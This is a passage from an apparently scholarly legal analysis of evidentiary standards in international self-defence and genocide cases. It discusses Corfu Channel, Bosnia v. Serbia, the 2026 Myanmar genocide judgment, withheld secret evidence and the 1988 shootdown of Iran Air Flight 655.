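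Neither example is strong. On Kitona, Green infers a balance-of-probabilities test because he finds no sign that the judges wanted clear and convincing proof. But Congo lost on this point, so a stricter test would have produced the same result. On the rebel movement, he relies on the judges' remark that there was not enough evidence to "suggest" Ugandan responsibility. But the judges did not hold that evidence suggesting responsibility would have been enough. Green also says that the finding that Uganda had unlawfully supported the movement rested on prima facie evidence, but Uganda had admitted that support, which is much stronger evidence.

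Green is right that a government could not learn the standard from this judgment. He describes the variation as arbitrary rather than biased, because it did not consistently favour either side. But he gives no example of the Court accepting a disputed armed attack on evidence that would have failed the clear and convincing test. His examples show that the judges used loose vocabulary, but are weaker evidence that they changed the threshold.

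### Standards that a government and another tribunal have named

Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American scholar of international law, looked for the standard in state practice rather than in court judgments. Green reports that she identified several occasions when the United States claimed to have "compelling" or "convincing" evidence for using force in self-defence. They include the bombing of Libya in 1986, the raid on Iraq in 1993 after a plot to kill former President George H. W. Bush, and the strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. She argues that American practice carries particular weight because few states can use force in self-defence on a significant scale.

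Green accepts that one state's practice cannot create a rule of customary law. A government also has reason to call its evidence convincing, whatever standard it thinks the law requires, and no international court tested the evidence on any of these occasions. The practice is more useful for showing what the United States has thought it had to say. A government that regularly claims convincing evidence in public will find it awkward to argue in court that a bare probability is enough.

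The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, by contrast, stated its standard of proof and applied it to claims arising from a whole war. Eritrea and Ethiopia fought from May 1998 until June 2000, and their peace agreement that December set up the Commission, a panel of arbitrators, to decide claims for loss and damage. In its first awards, issued in 2003 on prisoner-of-war claims, the Commission said it would require clear and convincing evidence, particularly because some of the accusations were so grave. It rejected the higher standard used in criminal trials because it was not judging the guilt of individuals.

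In December 2005, the same month as the ICJ's judgment in *Congo v. Uganda*, the Commission ruled on who had begun the war. Eritrea claimed self-defence, saying that Ethiopian forces had attacked its troops near the border town of Badme on 6 and 7 May 1998. The two governments gave very different accounts of those clashes, but the Commission did not have to choose between them. It found that the clashes, between small patrols along a remote and disputed border, were too minor to be an armed attack by either side. On 12 May, Eritrea had sent at least two brigades, with tanks and artillery, into Badme and other areas under Ethiopian administration. The Commission held that Eritrea had broken the ban on force and was liable to compensate Ethiopia.

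The award shows that a tribunal can state a demanding standard and still make a finding against one side. It offers less guidance on hard questions of attribution, because two brigades with tanks can be identified without serial numbers or radar tracks. The Commission avoided its most difficult factual dispute by relying on the gravity threshold, declaring in paragraph 11 that localised encounters between small infantry units are not armed attacks, even if people die. Christine Gray, a British authority on the use of force, objected that a border incident may sometimes be severe enough to count, and that the Commission should also have explained what an armed attack is.

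### Graver charges and "fully conclusive" evidence

In her *Oil Platforms* opinion, Higgins noted general agreement that a graver charge calls for more confidence in the evidence (paragraph 33). This principle is the best argument for a flexible standard, because wrongly finding that a state committed genocide does far more damage than wrongly finding that it broke a trade agreement, for which it may have to pay compensation. Green replies that every claim of armed attack raises the same question. That is a reason to apply the same standard to all such claims, but it doesn't explain why the standard should be clear and convincing evidence when the Court requires more in its gravest cases.

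The Court set out that higher requirement in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), in which Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of the 1990s. In paragraph 209 the judges held that charges of "exceptional gravity" against a state need evidence that is "fully conclusive", and they applied the same standard to attribution. In paragraph 210 they required a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, for the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide. Green considers the requirement for proving genocide itself close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

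The judges also had to decide how to prove genocidal intent, the aim of destroying a protected group at least in part, when no document or speech plainly stated it. They would infer intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference could reasonably be drawn (paragraph 373). Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, points out that public debate often confuses this rule of inference with the standard of proof, which sets how sure the judges must be. The rule of inference limits when they may infer a fact nobody witnessed from facts they have accepted.

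These requirements are hard to meet. In 2007 the Court found that genocide had occurred at Srebrenica but held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish it, according to Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026). Martin notes that in Croatia's later case against Serbia, the evidence did not meet the standard at all.

Bills, in a thesis that combines a count of the Court's practice with case studies, finds a similar division. The judges ask for "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence when the allegations are grave and for "sufficient" evidence in other cases. *Oil Platforms* does not fit this division neatly, because the judges found the evidence about the missile "not sufficient" and the evidence about the mine "not conclusive", although the question in both instances was whether Iran had attacked the United States.

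### The 2026 judgment against Myanmar

On 19 November 2026, the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. This was the first time it had found a state responsible for committing genocide (Mark Kersten, *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide*, Justice in Conflict, 2026).

The International Court of Justice gave the standard of proof one paragraph of its judgment, paragraph 80, and then devoted 49 paragraphs to the weight of different kinds of evidence. Marko Milanovic analysed the reasoning in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. He reports that in paragraph 80 the judges reaffirmed that evidence must be "fully conclusive" and tied the level of certainty to the seriousness of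 the allegation. In his view, this standard has in practice been the same as proof beyond reasonable doubt, a phrase the Court avoided because of its association with criminal trials.

The judges also weighed the findings of outside investigators partly by the standard of proof the investigators had used. A United Nations fact-finding mission had asked only whether there were reasonable grounds to believe something had happened, so the judges treated its findings with some caution, though they thought its methods rigorous. They gave considerable weight to reports from a second United Nations body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which had collected evidence with proof beyond reasonable doubt in mind (paragraph 119). An independent inquiry into an alleged armed attack would presumably help a state's case more if the investigators had used a strict standard.

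The Court kept the strict test for inferring intent and clarified it in paragraphs 438 to 443. Genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but it need not be the only intention the state had. An army can be fighting insurgents and also trying to destroy part of a group. Myanmar said its forces were conducting counter-terrorism operations. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), an unofficial guide to the judgment, the majority thought many features of the operations were inconsistent with that purpose (paragraph 453) and was "fully convinced" of the intent to destroy (paragraph 468). The standard still had some effect on the result, because the judges held that one of the four kinds of genocidal act alleged had not been conclusively proved (paragraph 372).

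The six dissenting judges did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations, but thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) emphasises that the majority and the dissenters agreed on the rule but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. The dissenters also accused the majority of following the earlier case law in form while weakening it in practice. Milanovic, writing on EJIL: Talk!, considers this partly accurate as a description, because the majority assessed the evidence more flexibly than the Court had before, but finds the majority's approach legitimate on the whole.

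Fifteen judges had the same stated standard and the same evidence, yet they split nine to six, so stating a standard does not necessarily make judgments predictable. Higgins and Green are still right to ask for one, because it would at least show where the judges disagree. Klamberg's further proposal may be as useful. He wants courts to have a method for testing whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation, and whether that explanation excludes the one alleged. In *Oil Platforms*, such a method would have required the judges to test Iran's suggestion that Iraq had laid the mine.

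The accused state would still not have to prove its innocence. Just Security's discussion of Myanmar's arguments distinguishes the legal burden, which stays with the accuser, from the tactical choice a state faces once the evidence supports an inference against it. The accused state can offer another explanation, or stay silent and run a greater risk of losing.

### Whether an armed attack is among the gravest charges

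The Court has not said whether an accusation of armed attack needs "fully conclusive" evidence. Milanovic thinks this standard applies to crimes against humanity and war crimes as well as to genocide, and disagrees with Judge Hilary Charlesworth on this point. His view could easily be extended to armed attacks, which the Court describes as the "most grave" uses of force.

The origin of the rule supports taking that step. In paragraph 209 of *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court relied on *Corfu Channel* (1949), a case about mines that had damaged British warships. One witness had implicated Yugoslavia in laying the mines, but the Court said that a charge of such exceptional gravity required a degree of certainty that the evidence had not reached. The rule therefore comes from an accusation of secret minelaying, which is very close to what the United States alleged against Iran.

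The self-defence judgments imply a less strict standard. In *Congo v. Uganda* the judges held that Uganda's intervention was a grave violation of the ban on force (paragraph 165), but they had spoken of convincing evidence when establishing the facts. They could have drawn on *Corfu Channel* for a stricter formula, as they did two years later for genocide. Genocide also requires proof of a particular intention, which an armed attack generally does not, although the judges in *Oil Platforms* asked whether Iran had aimed at American ships.

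Both sides in a self-defence case face serious charges, so the gravity of the charges does not favour only one of them. If the judges wrongly accept that an armed attack took place, they label an innocent state the attacker and excuse the force used against it. If they wrongly reject a true claim, they treat the victim's response as unlawful force. The burden of proof already places the risk of error on the state claiming self-defence, and requiring near-certainty would increase that risk greatly.

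The three judgments are therefore best read as requiring clear and convincing evidence, though the case that they require at least this much is much stronger than the case that they require no more. A government that can show only that its accusation is probably true should expect to lose. One with clear and convincing evidence can reasonably argue that this is enough, but its opponent can cite *Corfu Channel* to argue for a higher standard.

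## Corfu Channel (1949) and Bosnia v. Serbia (2007): evidence withheld as a military secret

In *Corfu Channel*, the judges asked Britain for naval orders, and Britain refused on grounds of secrecy without the refusal counting against it. Nearly sixty years later, in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, Serbia withheld parts of its wartime defence minutes from the Court, also with no apparent harm to its case. In both cases, the other side had to prove what the secret papers might have shown. A state that pleads self-defence has to prove its own case, so it cannot expect to withhold its evidence without weakening that case.

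### The mines off Albania

On 22 October 1946 two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the strait between the Greek island of Corfu and Albania. The Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945 without finding any. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine in Albanian waters off the Bay of Saranda. The *Volage* took it in tow and hit another. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines of the German GY type at the same spot.

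In March 1948 the two governments agreed to ask the Court whether Albania was responsible for the explosions and whether the Royal Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty. The Court answered both questions in its *Judgment of 9 April 1949*, which lawyers cite by page because it has no numbered paragraphs.

Britain never withdrew its allegation that Albania had laid the mines, but it offered no evidence, and Albania had no navy. Britain mainly argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. This argument depended on Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, who swore that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers at the port of Sibenik. He said the ships left around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions.

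The judges heard Kovacic over four days and sent two naval experts to Sibenik to check his story. On pages 16 and 17 they held that his story was not enough, without deciding whether he was telling the truth. He had not seen anyone lay the mines, and the judges had no direct confirmation of what he said other people had told him. They required a higher degree of certainty here because the charge was of exceptional gravity. Britain also argued that Yugoslavia was the only state in the area with GY mines, but the judges did not find it proven that Yugoslavia had any. They concluded that it remained unknown who had laid the minefield.

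Defectors often give intelligence services this kind of evidence, in which the account of the preparations is first-hand but the account of the operation itself is only hearsay. It did not convince the Court in 1949, though it may be enough for a government.

### Inference when the other state controls the territory

Britain won on the more modest argument that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The judges first held, on page 18, that a state's control over its territory does not by itself show that the state knew of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. The judges in *Nicaragua* reasoned the same way when they refused to assume that Nicaragua's government knew about every arms shipment.

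But exclusive control also prevents the victim from collecting direct proof. The judges therefore allowed a victim in that position "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. The rule lets a victim use more kinds of evidence without lowering the standard of proof.

Albania's behaviour supported the inference. Albania watched the strait closely. Its coastal battery had fired towards two British cruisers in May 1946, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement. When Britain found the minefield, Albania protested to the United Nations about the minesweepers but not about whoever had mined its waters. It also held no inquiry, although Greece had set one up at once.

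The judges then had to decide whether the lookouts could have seen the minelaying. They appointed three naval officers, from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, as experts under Article 50 of the Statute. The officers' first report was not entirely conclusive, so the judges asked them to go to Albania, and two went. They estimated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours and had passed about 500 metres from the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949 they tested a small motor ship with no lights. Observers at one lookout post heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw the ship at 570 metres. The experts thought it indisputable that a normal lookout in normal weather would have noticed the operation.

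The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge (p. 22). Albania also had almost two hours to warn the British ships after its lookouts saw them coming. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, and in December 1949 it awarded Britain £843,947.

Judge Milovan Zoričić of Yugoslavia dissented on this point. He noted that the experts had assumed normal lookouts and normal weather, although nobody knew which night the mines were laid. He also thought that Albania's new government might have behaved oddly because it had no experience of diplomacy. The unknown weather is a gap in the proof, though minelayers would presumably have struggled to lay two careful rows of mines in a storm.

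Britain proved only that Albania knew about the mines and gave no warning. That was enough for compensation but would not establish an armed attack by Albania, because knowing about someone else's attack is different from carrying it out.

### The naval orders that Britain kept back

On the second question, Albania had to show that Britain had acted unlawfully. Warships may sail through an international strait in peacetime without permission if their passage is innocent, which broadly means it does not threaten the coastal state. Albania argued that the four ships had come to intimidate it and to spy on its defences.

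Albania's best evidence was a report that the commander of the British ship *Volage* wrote the day after the explosions. He said his ship had made the most of its chances "to study Albanian defences at close range", and he mentioned a set of naval orders called XCU. The judges used Article 49 of the Statute to ask Britain for the orders. Britain's representative pleaded naval secrecy, and the British witnesses declined to answer questions about the orders.

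The judges acknowledged on page 32 that they could not know what the orders contained. But they said they could not draw from the refusal "any conclusions differing from those to which the actual events gave rise". The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position, and they had not opened fire even after two of them hit mines. The judges also thought the crews had good reason to study the coast after the explosions, because they might have come under fire. They held by fourteen votes to two that the passage was lawful.

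The judges declined to draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against a party because it withheld evidence it could have produced. Their reasoning is sound on how the ships behaved, which witnesses and telegrams described, but weaker on why the ships went, because the orders might have been the best evidence of that. Britain's representative said the orders dealt only with what to do if the coast opened fire, and Albania could not check this.

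The judges did count Albania's silence against it, treating its failure to protest about the minefield as evidence that it knew about the mines. Their different treatment of Britain is defensible, because other evidence, including the experiment at sea, also indicated that Albania knew. Still, Albania lost partly because of what it had not told the United Nations, while Britain's refusal to give the Court information did not hurt its case.

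The judges were stricter when a party wanted to rely on part of a document. During the hearings, one side submitted a copy of an extract, and the judges ruled that they could accept it only if they received the complete original document. A government that submits only one helpful page of an intelligence report may meet the same objection.

### Minesweeping to collect evidence

The Court did rule for Albania on the minesweeping. After the explosions, Britain announced it would sweep the channel, and Albania refused to allow this in its waters. The Royal Navy swept the channel anyway on 12 and 13 November 1946, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. Britain conceded that international law did not, in principle, permit such an operation, but argued that it had to secure the mines before the minelayers or the Albanian authorities could remove them. It claimed a right to intervene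 in another state's territory to obtain evidence for an international court, and also pleaded self-help.

The judges rejected both arguments (p. 35). They regarded the supposed right of intervention as "the manifestation of a policy of force". They thought a right to seize evidence was especially dangerous, because in practice only the most powerful states could use it, and they might use it to pervert international justice. Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions was an extenuating circumstance but did not make the sweep lawful. The Court held unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty.

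Yet the judges used what the sweep had found. They identified the cause of the explosions by comparing the damage to the ships with the mines that the Navy had cut. Britain therefore benefited from evidence it had obtained unlawfully, and Albania's only remedy was the Court's declaration that the sweep had broken international law. Albania received nothing more partly because the sweep had done no damage and Albania had asked for no money. A state that killed people in a raid to collect evidence would probably face a claim for compensation as well.

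### The blacked-out minutes of Serbia's defence council

Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia raised the problem of secrecy again. To win, Bosnia had to show that genocide had occurred and that Serbia was responsible for it. Evidence on both points might have been in the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council. The council was set up in 1992, when Serbia and Montenegro formed what remained of Yugoslavia, and it brought together the country's political and military leaders.

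The United Nations criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, also in The Hague, already had the minutes. It tried individuals, including Slobodan Milošević, the former Serbian leader. His prosecutors needed two years of talks, court orders and diplomatic pressure to get the papers, according to a 2007 *New York Times* report quoted in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*. Lawyers involved told the newspaper that officials from Belgrade openly wanted passages removed to protect Serbia's case at the International Court of Justice. The tribunal agreed to keep parts of the papers from the public. History News Network's *Court ruled for Serbia in genocide case without seeing full war archive* explains that the tribunal's own judges and lawyers could read the full text, but Bosnia's lawyers had only the blacked-out version.

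On 28 December 2005, two months before the hearings, Bosnia asked the Court to order Serbia to produce a number of documents, and in January it narrowed the request to the blacked-out passages. On 2 February 2006 the judges decided not to make the order "at this stage of the proceedings", but reserved the right to do so later (International Court of Justice 2007, para. 44). Bosnia tried again during the hearings, arguing that Serbia should not be free to answer quotations from the censored minutes when only Serbia could read the rest. Serbia replied that its authorities had classified the passages as a military secret and a matter of national security.

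The judges never made the order. In paragraph 206 they explained that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the tribunal's public records, and had made ample use of it. They wrote that they had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that the Court might draw its own conclusions from the missing passages, but did not say what, if anything, they concluded from those passages. Bosnia had also asked them to reverse the burden of proof on attribution, and they did not.

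The Court then held that Serbia had not committed genocide. That result makes the explanation in paragraph 206 hard to accept, because a party can have thousands of documents and still lack the few that would prove who gave the orders. Sakib Softić, who represented Bosnia, complained of the Court's reasoning in *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, published by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting. Some observers blamed his team for not pressing the request harder, but according to the judgment, Bosnia made it twice.

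The *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007, para. 35) called this explanation "worse than" the failure to act. Al-Khasawneh thought it reasonable to expect that the full minutes would have shed light on both intent and attribution. He also pointed out that Article 49 requires the Court to take note of a refusal to produce documents, but the majority had noted only Bosnia's suggestion. In his view the Court should have asked for the minutes and, if Serbia refused, either shifted the burden of proof or drawn inferences more freely.

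Al-Khasawneh relied on the passage about inference in *Corfu Channel*, which supports his argument for freer inference but not his argument for shifting the burden of proof. Just before the lines he quoted, the Court had said that territorial control does not shift that burden. It also drew no inference when Britain withheld the XCU orders. His argument for freer inference is much stronger, since a government controls its secret archive at least as completely as its coast. But Bosnia would still have had to leave no room for reasonable doubt, and the redactions alone could not show what the hidden text said.

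It is uncertain whether the passages would have changed the result. Balkan Witness, a website that collects articles on the Yugoslav wars, lists a November 2007 report by Edina Becirevic, according to which documents published in Montenegro "hint" that the ruling may have been wrong. If the judges had ordered Serbia to produce the minutes, Serbia would have had to comply or openly refuse, and the judges would have had to decide what a refusal meant.

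### Closed hearings and evidence for judges only

The Court can ask for more evidence than it usually does. Article 48 of the Statute allows it to make "all arrangements connected with the taking of evidence", and Article 62 of its Rules allows it to arrange for a witness to attend. Tomka and Proulx note that the Court has used Article 49 of the Statute several times, but the four cases they cite, including *Corfu Channel*, all date from its first decade.

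The Court can also close hearings to the public. Under Article 46 of the Statute, hearings are public unless the Court decides otherwise or the parties demand privacy. *The value of public hearings* describes this power as broad, and under Article 59 of the Rules it can cover all or part of a hearing. In 2014, the Court heard some witnesses in private in Croatia's genocide case against Serbia. In Bosnia's case, it took the milder step of withholding the transcripts of witness testimony until the hearings had ended.

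These measures can protect a frightened witness or keep a document out of the newspapers, but they do little for a state that wants to keep its methods secret from its opponent, which still receives every document under Article 43. If a government bombs a site because an informant inside described it, the file must be kept from the informant's own government, which would be the opposing party in the case.

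Neither the Statute nor the Rules provides for judges to read such evidence without showing it to the other party, and Article 43 of the Statute seems to rule this out unless that party agrees. In December 1948 the *Corfu Channel* judges did admit one document whose examination was subject to conditions, but the other party had consented, and the judges said their decision could not serve as a precedent. A state that another has just bombed has little reason to consent.

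There is also good reason to let the accused state answer secret evidence, because the evidence can be wrong and that state often knows best what a building was for or where an official was on a particular day. If the judges in *Oil Platforms* had seen the satellite images with only the American explanation, they might have believed it.

As a compromise, the Court could have neutral experts inspect the secret material under Article 50 and report only their conclusions. The opposing state would then have less chance to challenge the evidence than the parties had in *Corfu Channel*, where both sides' experts attended the tests in Albania and both sides could comment on the findings. Because it could not see the basis of the report, it could only attack the report as a whole. The judges would also have to trust conclusions they could not check, which the Court refused to do with Uganda's unsourced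 intelligence in 2005.

### How the Yugoslavia tribunal handled secret information

The Yugoslavia tribunal did have a procedure for intelligence. Under Rule 70 of its Rules of Procedure and Evidence, a government could give the prosecutor information in confidence, solely as a lead to other evidence. The prosecutor could not disclose the information or its source without that government's consent. If the government agreed to its use at trial, the prosecutor had to show it to the accused first. The judges could not then order the government to hand over more, but they could exclude the evidence if fairness required it.

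Wesley Clark, the American general who had commanded NATO forces during the Kosovo war, testified against Milošević under this rule in December 2003. American officials attended and could ask for deletions from the transcript before it became public. Milošević could still hear the testimony and question Clark. At the International Court of Justice, Al-Khasawneh later quoted part of the testimony, in which Clark described a conversation with Milošević about the Srebrenica massacre.

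Even this procedure did not let the judges convict an accused on evidence he had never seen. It also suited a criminal trial better than a dispute between states. The government that owned the secret was not a party there, and the accused was a prisoner who could not change a country's military codes or order an informant's arrest. In a self-defence case the opponent is another state, which could do both.

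The first half of Rule 70 is easier to adopt because a government doesn't need the Court's permission. It can use secret intelligence to look for evidence it is willing to show, such as debris, commercial records or a witness who has left the country. It has to do this early, because a strike may destroy the remaining evidence.

### Why silence costs a state that pleads self-defence more

Britain and Serbia could withhold secret documents with little harm to their own cases because the other side bore the burden of proof. Albania had to show that the British passage was unlawful, and Bosnia had to show that Serbia was responsible for genocide, so the missing documents left gaps in Albania's and Bosnia's evidence.

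If a state that pleads self-defence keeps its evidence secret, as the United States did in *Nicaragua*, it leaves a gap in its own case. The judges can find the attack unproved without drawing an adverse inference, even if they accept that the state's reasons for secrecy are honest.

The state that was bombed can meanwhile refuse to open its own archives. The state claiming self-defence might then cite *Corfu Channel* and argue that the court should draw inferences more freely because its opponent had exclusive control of the place where the proof was. That would be a fair argument, but the court would still need other facts to infer from. Britain could point to Albania's coastal guns, its diplomatic notes and an experiment that both sides had watched. A government whose only other facts are secret would have nothing comparable to show the judges.

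## Iran Air Flight 655 (1988): when the state was wrong about the facts

On 3 July 1988 the United States Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was plainly wrong, whereas in the earlier cases governments had failed to prove that they were right about an attack. The United States admitted the error within days but still claimed self-defence. Iran sued, and the two governments settled before the International Court of Justice could rule. The Court has still not squarely decided whether to judge a state by what it reasonably believed or by what was true.

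### The shootdown and the ship's own data

Iran Air Flight 655 was an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast, to Dubai. The *Vincennes* and another American warship were fighting Iranian patrol boats below the plane. The *Vincennes* launched two missiles and destroyed the plane in Iranian airspace, according to Iran's written argument, which the International Court of Justice has published.

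The United States sent the Security Council an Article 51 report on 6 July (official Spanish version in UN Security Council, *Carta de fecha 6 de julio de 1988 dirigida al Presidente*, 1988). It said that Iranian boats had fired on an American helicopter and later turned towards the two warships, which sank two of the boats. It also said that during this fight the *Vincennes* had fired on what its crew believed was a hostile Iranian military aircraft, after repeated warnings went unanswered. The United States expressed deep regret and promised a full investigation. President Reagan had already told Congress that "we regard this incident as closed", according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security.

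The letter based the claim of self-defence on the attack by the boats. On that account, the crew made a mistake about one target in a fight that had already begun, so the United States did not have to argue that a false belief can create a right of self-defence when nobody has attacked. But the letter also placed the *Vincennes* in international waters. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, who had been the highest-ranking American officer in 1988, acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

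An American military inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's accounts with the data recorded by the ship's combat system. The recordings showed the plane climbing inside a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one had reported a military code. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack might have led them to misread correct data. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, found that most of the warnings had gone out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

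According to Sen and Ahmad's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), the US Defense Department concluded that the crew had made an honest and reasonable mistake and had not been negligent. They add that the ICAO investigation did not address whether the mistake was honest or reasonable.

The answer depends partly on whose knowledge counts. The captain had a few minutes to decide and relied on what his crew told him, so his own belief may have been reasonable. But the ship's computer had the correct information all along. If a court attributes the mistake to the ship or the whole navy, it is much harder to excuse.

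### Iran's case and the settlement

Iran sued on 17 May 1989. As in *Oil Platforms*, it needed a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction, and it relied on two aviation treaties, the Chicago Convention of 1944 and the Montreal Convention of 1971. The International Court of Justice's overview of the case, *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, notes that Iran also challenged a decision on the incident by ICAO's governing council.

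In March 1991 the United States objected that the Court had no jurisdiction. Iran complained in its reply, which the Court also published, that the Americans were still pleading self-defence and the protection of essential security interests. The Court set a hearing on jurisdiction for 12 September 1994, but that August the two governments asked the Court to postpone it because they were negotiating. The Court closed the case on 22 February 1996 without ruling on the shootdown.

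Under the *Settlement Agreement* published by the International Court of Justice, the United States paid Iran $131.8 million. The heirs of the 248 Iranian victims received $61.8 million of this, an average of just under $250,000 per victim. The other $70 million settled unrelated disputes about frozen bank accounts and other financial assets, as the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) records. Three Iranian members of that tribunal said that most of the money was evidently for the case before the Court, which does not match the stated division.

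The agreement repeats that the United States regarded the incident as a "terrible human tragedy" and deeply regretted the loss of life. It contains no admission of liability, and it provides that the settlement is not a legal precedent.

The payment is therefore weak evidence of what the law required. The United States announced almost at once that it would compensate the families, as it noted in its objections to the International Court of Justice. Governments often make such payments *ex gratia*, meaning without accepting any legal duty to pay. Vice-President George Bush defended the crew in the Security Council in July 1988 and blamed Iran for sending the Airbus into a battle zone, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bush Delivers the U.S. Case to the United Nations*. The settlement did not require the United States to withdraw that defence.

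### The case for judging a state by its reasonable belief

In January 2020 Iran made a similar mistake. Hours after it fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, one of its air defence units shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing 176 people. Marko Milanovic responded with a series of posts on EJIL: Talk! about mistakes of fact, meaning honest but false beliefs on which a state bases its use of force. He also raised the case of a government that relies on imperfect intelligence, strikes another state and later learns there was no attack.

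Milanovic distinguished three possible rules: an honest mistake excuses the state, an honest mistake excuses it only if the mistake was also reasonable, or no mistake excuses it.

The main argument for considering belief is that nobody can act on hindsight. Steinhoff (2020), in *The indispensable mental element of justification*, objects that a test based purely on the facts cannot guide action. A captain who may use force only against real attackers still has to decide whether the contact on the radar is one. This is a good argument against blaming the captain, but a weaker one about who should pay compensation. A state that knows it must pay for every error has a reason to train its crews better and to wait longer when it can.

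National criminal laws often excuse people who defend themselves against an attack they only imagined. England is especially lenient because the belief need only be genuine. In 1999 a London police officer killed Henry Stanley after mistaking the table leg he was carrying in a plastic bag for a sawn-off shotgun. *The Police Are Innocent as Long as* (2018) recounts that the officer escaped prosecution because his belief was genuine. In Botswana the mistake must also be reasonable, according to CJAD's *Mistake of fact*, a collection of national laws. The collection gives a similar rule for Latvia, where the person must be someone who could not and should not have recognised the error.

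These laws determine whether a person is punished, whereas the International Court of Justice decides whether one state owes something to another. Civil claims for damages are a closer comparison, and in those claims English law seems to require a reasonable belief, as Regojo Montero notes in a thesis on airliners shot down by mistake. National law therefore offers little support for excusing a state whose belief was sincere but unreasonable.

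Human rights law supports the same conclusion. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of British soldiers who killed three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that they were about to set off a car bomb. The judges excused the soldiers, who had good reason to believe what their superiors had told them. But by ten votes to nine, they held the United Kingdom responsible, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. Sen and Ahmad therefore miss part of the ruling when they cite it as a case in which an honest belief excused the state. The same reasoning could excuse the captain of the *Vincennes* and leave the United States responsible for how his ship handled its data.

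Milanovic thinks that an honest and reasonable mistake might excuse a defensive reaction on the spot, when the danger seems "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The phrase comes from US Secretary of State Daniel Webster's protest about the British raid on the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. A strike that a government has planned for weeks would hardly qualify. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, has no such limit. It would let a state defend itself if the state reasonably determines that an attack has happened or is about to happen, and would assess that decision on the information available when the state made it.

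### The case for judging a state by the truth

Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the natural meaning is that there must be an attack. The 2001 articles on state responsibility, drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, list the circumstances that can excuse a breach of international law, and mistake is not among them.

*Oil Platforms* did not settle whether a state can claim self-defence when it was sincerely mistaken about the facts. Sen and Ahmad argue that it did, because the Court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective". But that phrase concerned a state's discretion, and neither side in the case admitted to a mistake about who had attacked. Still, if the Court asks whether Iran in fact fired a missile, evidence that the United States sincerely thought so will carry little weight.

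Sen and Ahmad also rely on the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, when a Russian fleet in the North Sea fired on British trawlers it mistook for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission of inquiry found that the Russians had not been justified in opening fire, although it did not accuse their admiral of military negligence. This is the closest precedent for judging a state by the actual facts rather than by what it believed, but it predates the ban on the use of force. Clearing an officer of negligence is also not quite the same as finding his mistake reasonable.

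State practice since then is mixed. According to Milanovic, several governments, including those of the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Brazil, seemed to accept in 1988 that a mistake of fact might relieve the United States of responsibility. But Sen and Ahmad find the statements in the Security Council too contradictory to establish a rule of customary law.

The argument from fairness is simpler. The passengers of Flight 655 and their families did nothing to cause the mistake, but they bear the whole loss if the mistake makes the strike lawful.

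Philosophers and criminal lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake justifies an act, making it rightful, or merely excuses the person who did it. *The Role of Reasonableness in Self-Defence* defends the view that it justifies the act. Applying that view to states would create a further danger. States have no right of self-defence against lawful force, so an innocent country would have to let the bombers through. If the mistake is only an excuse, the strike remains wrongful and the country keeps its right to defend itself.

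But no central court has compulsory jurisdiction to decide whether the excuse is good, as Vidmar points out. A government could therefore claim that it had believed it faced an attack, withhold its reasons and never face a judge. Iran, for example, first blamed mechanical trouble for the 2020 crash. Even after it admitted shooting the plane down, it published no interviews that would help outsiders judge what the missile crew had believed, according to Sen and Ahmad. They would hold the state liable whatever it believed, because the victims could hardly prove that a belief was dishonest.

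### Excusing the mistake but compensating the victims

A middle position would excuse a state that made a reasonable mistake, so that it had not acted wrongfully, but would still require it to compensate the people it harmed. Under Article 27 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state that relies on one of the listed excuses may still owe compensation for material loss, although the article does not specify when. Mistake is not on the list, so the rule would apply only by analogy.

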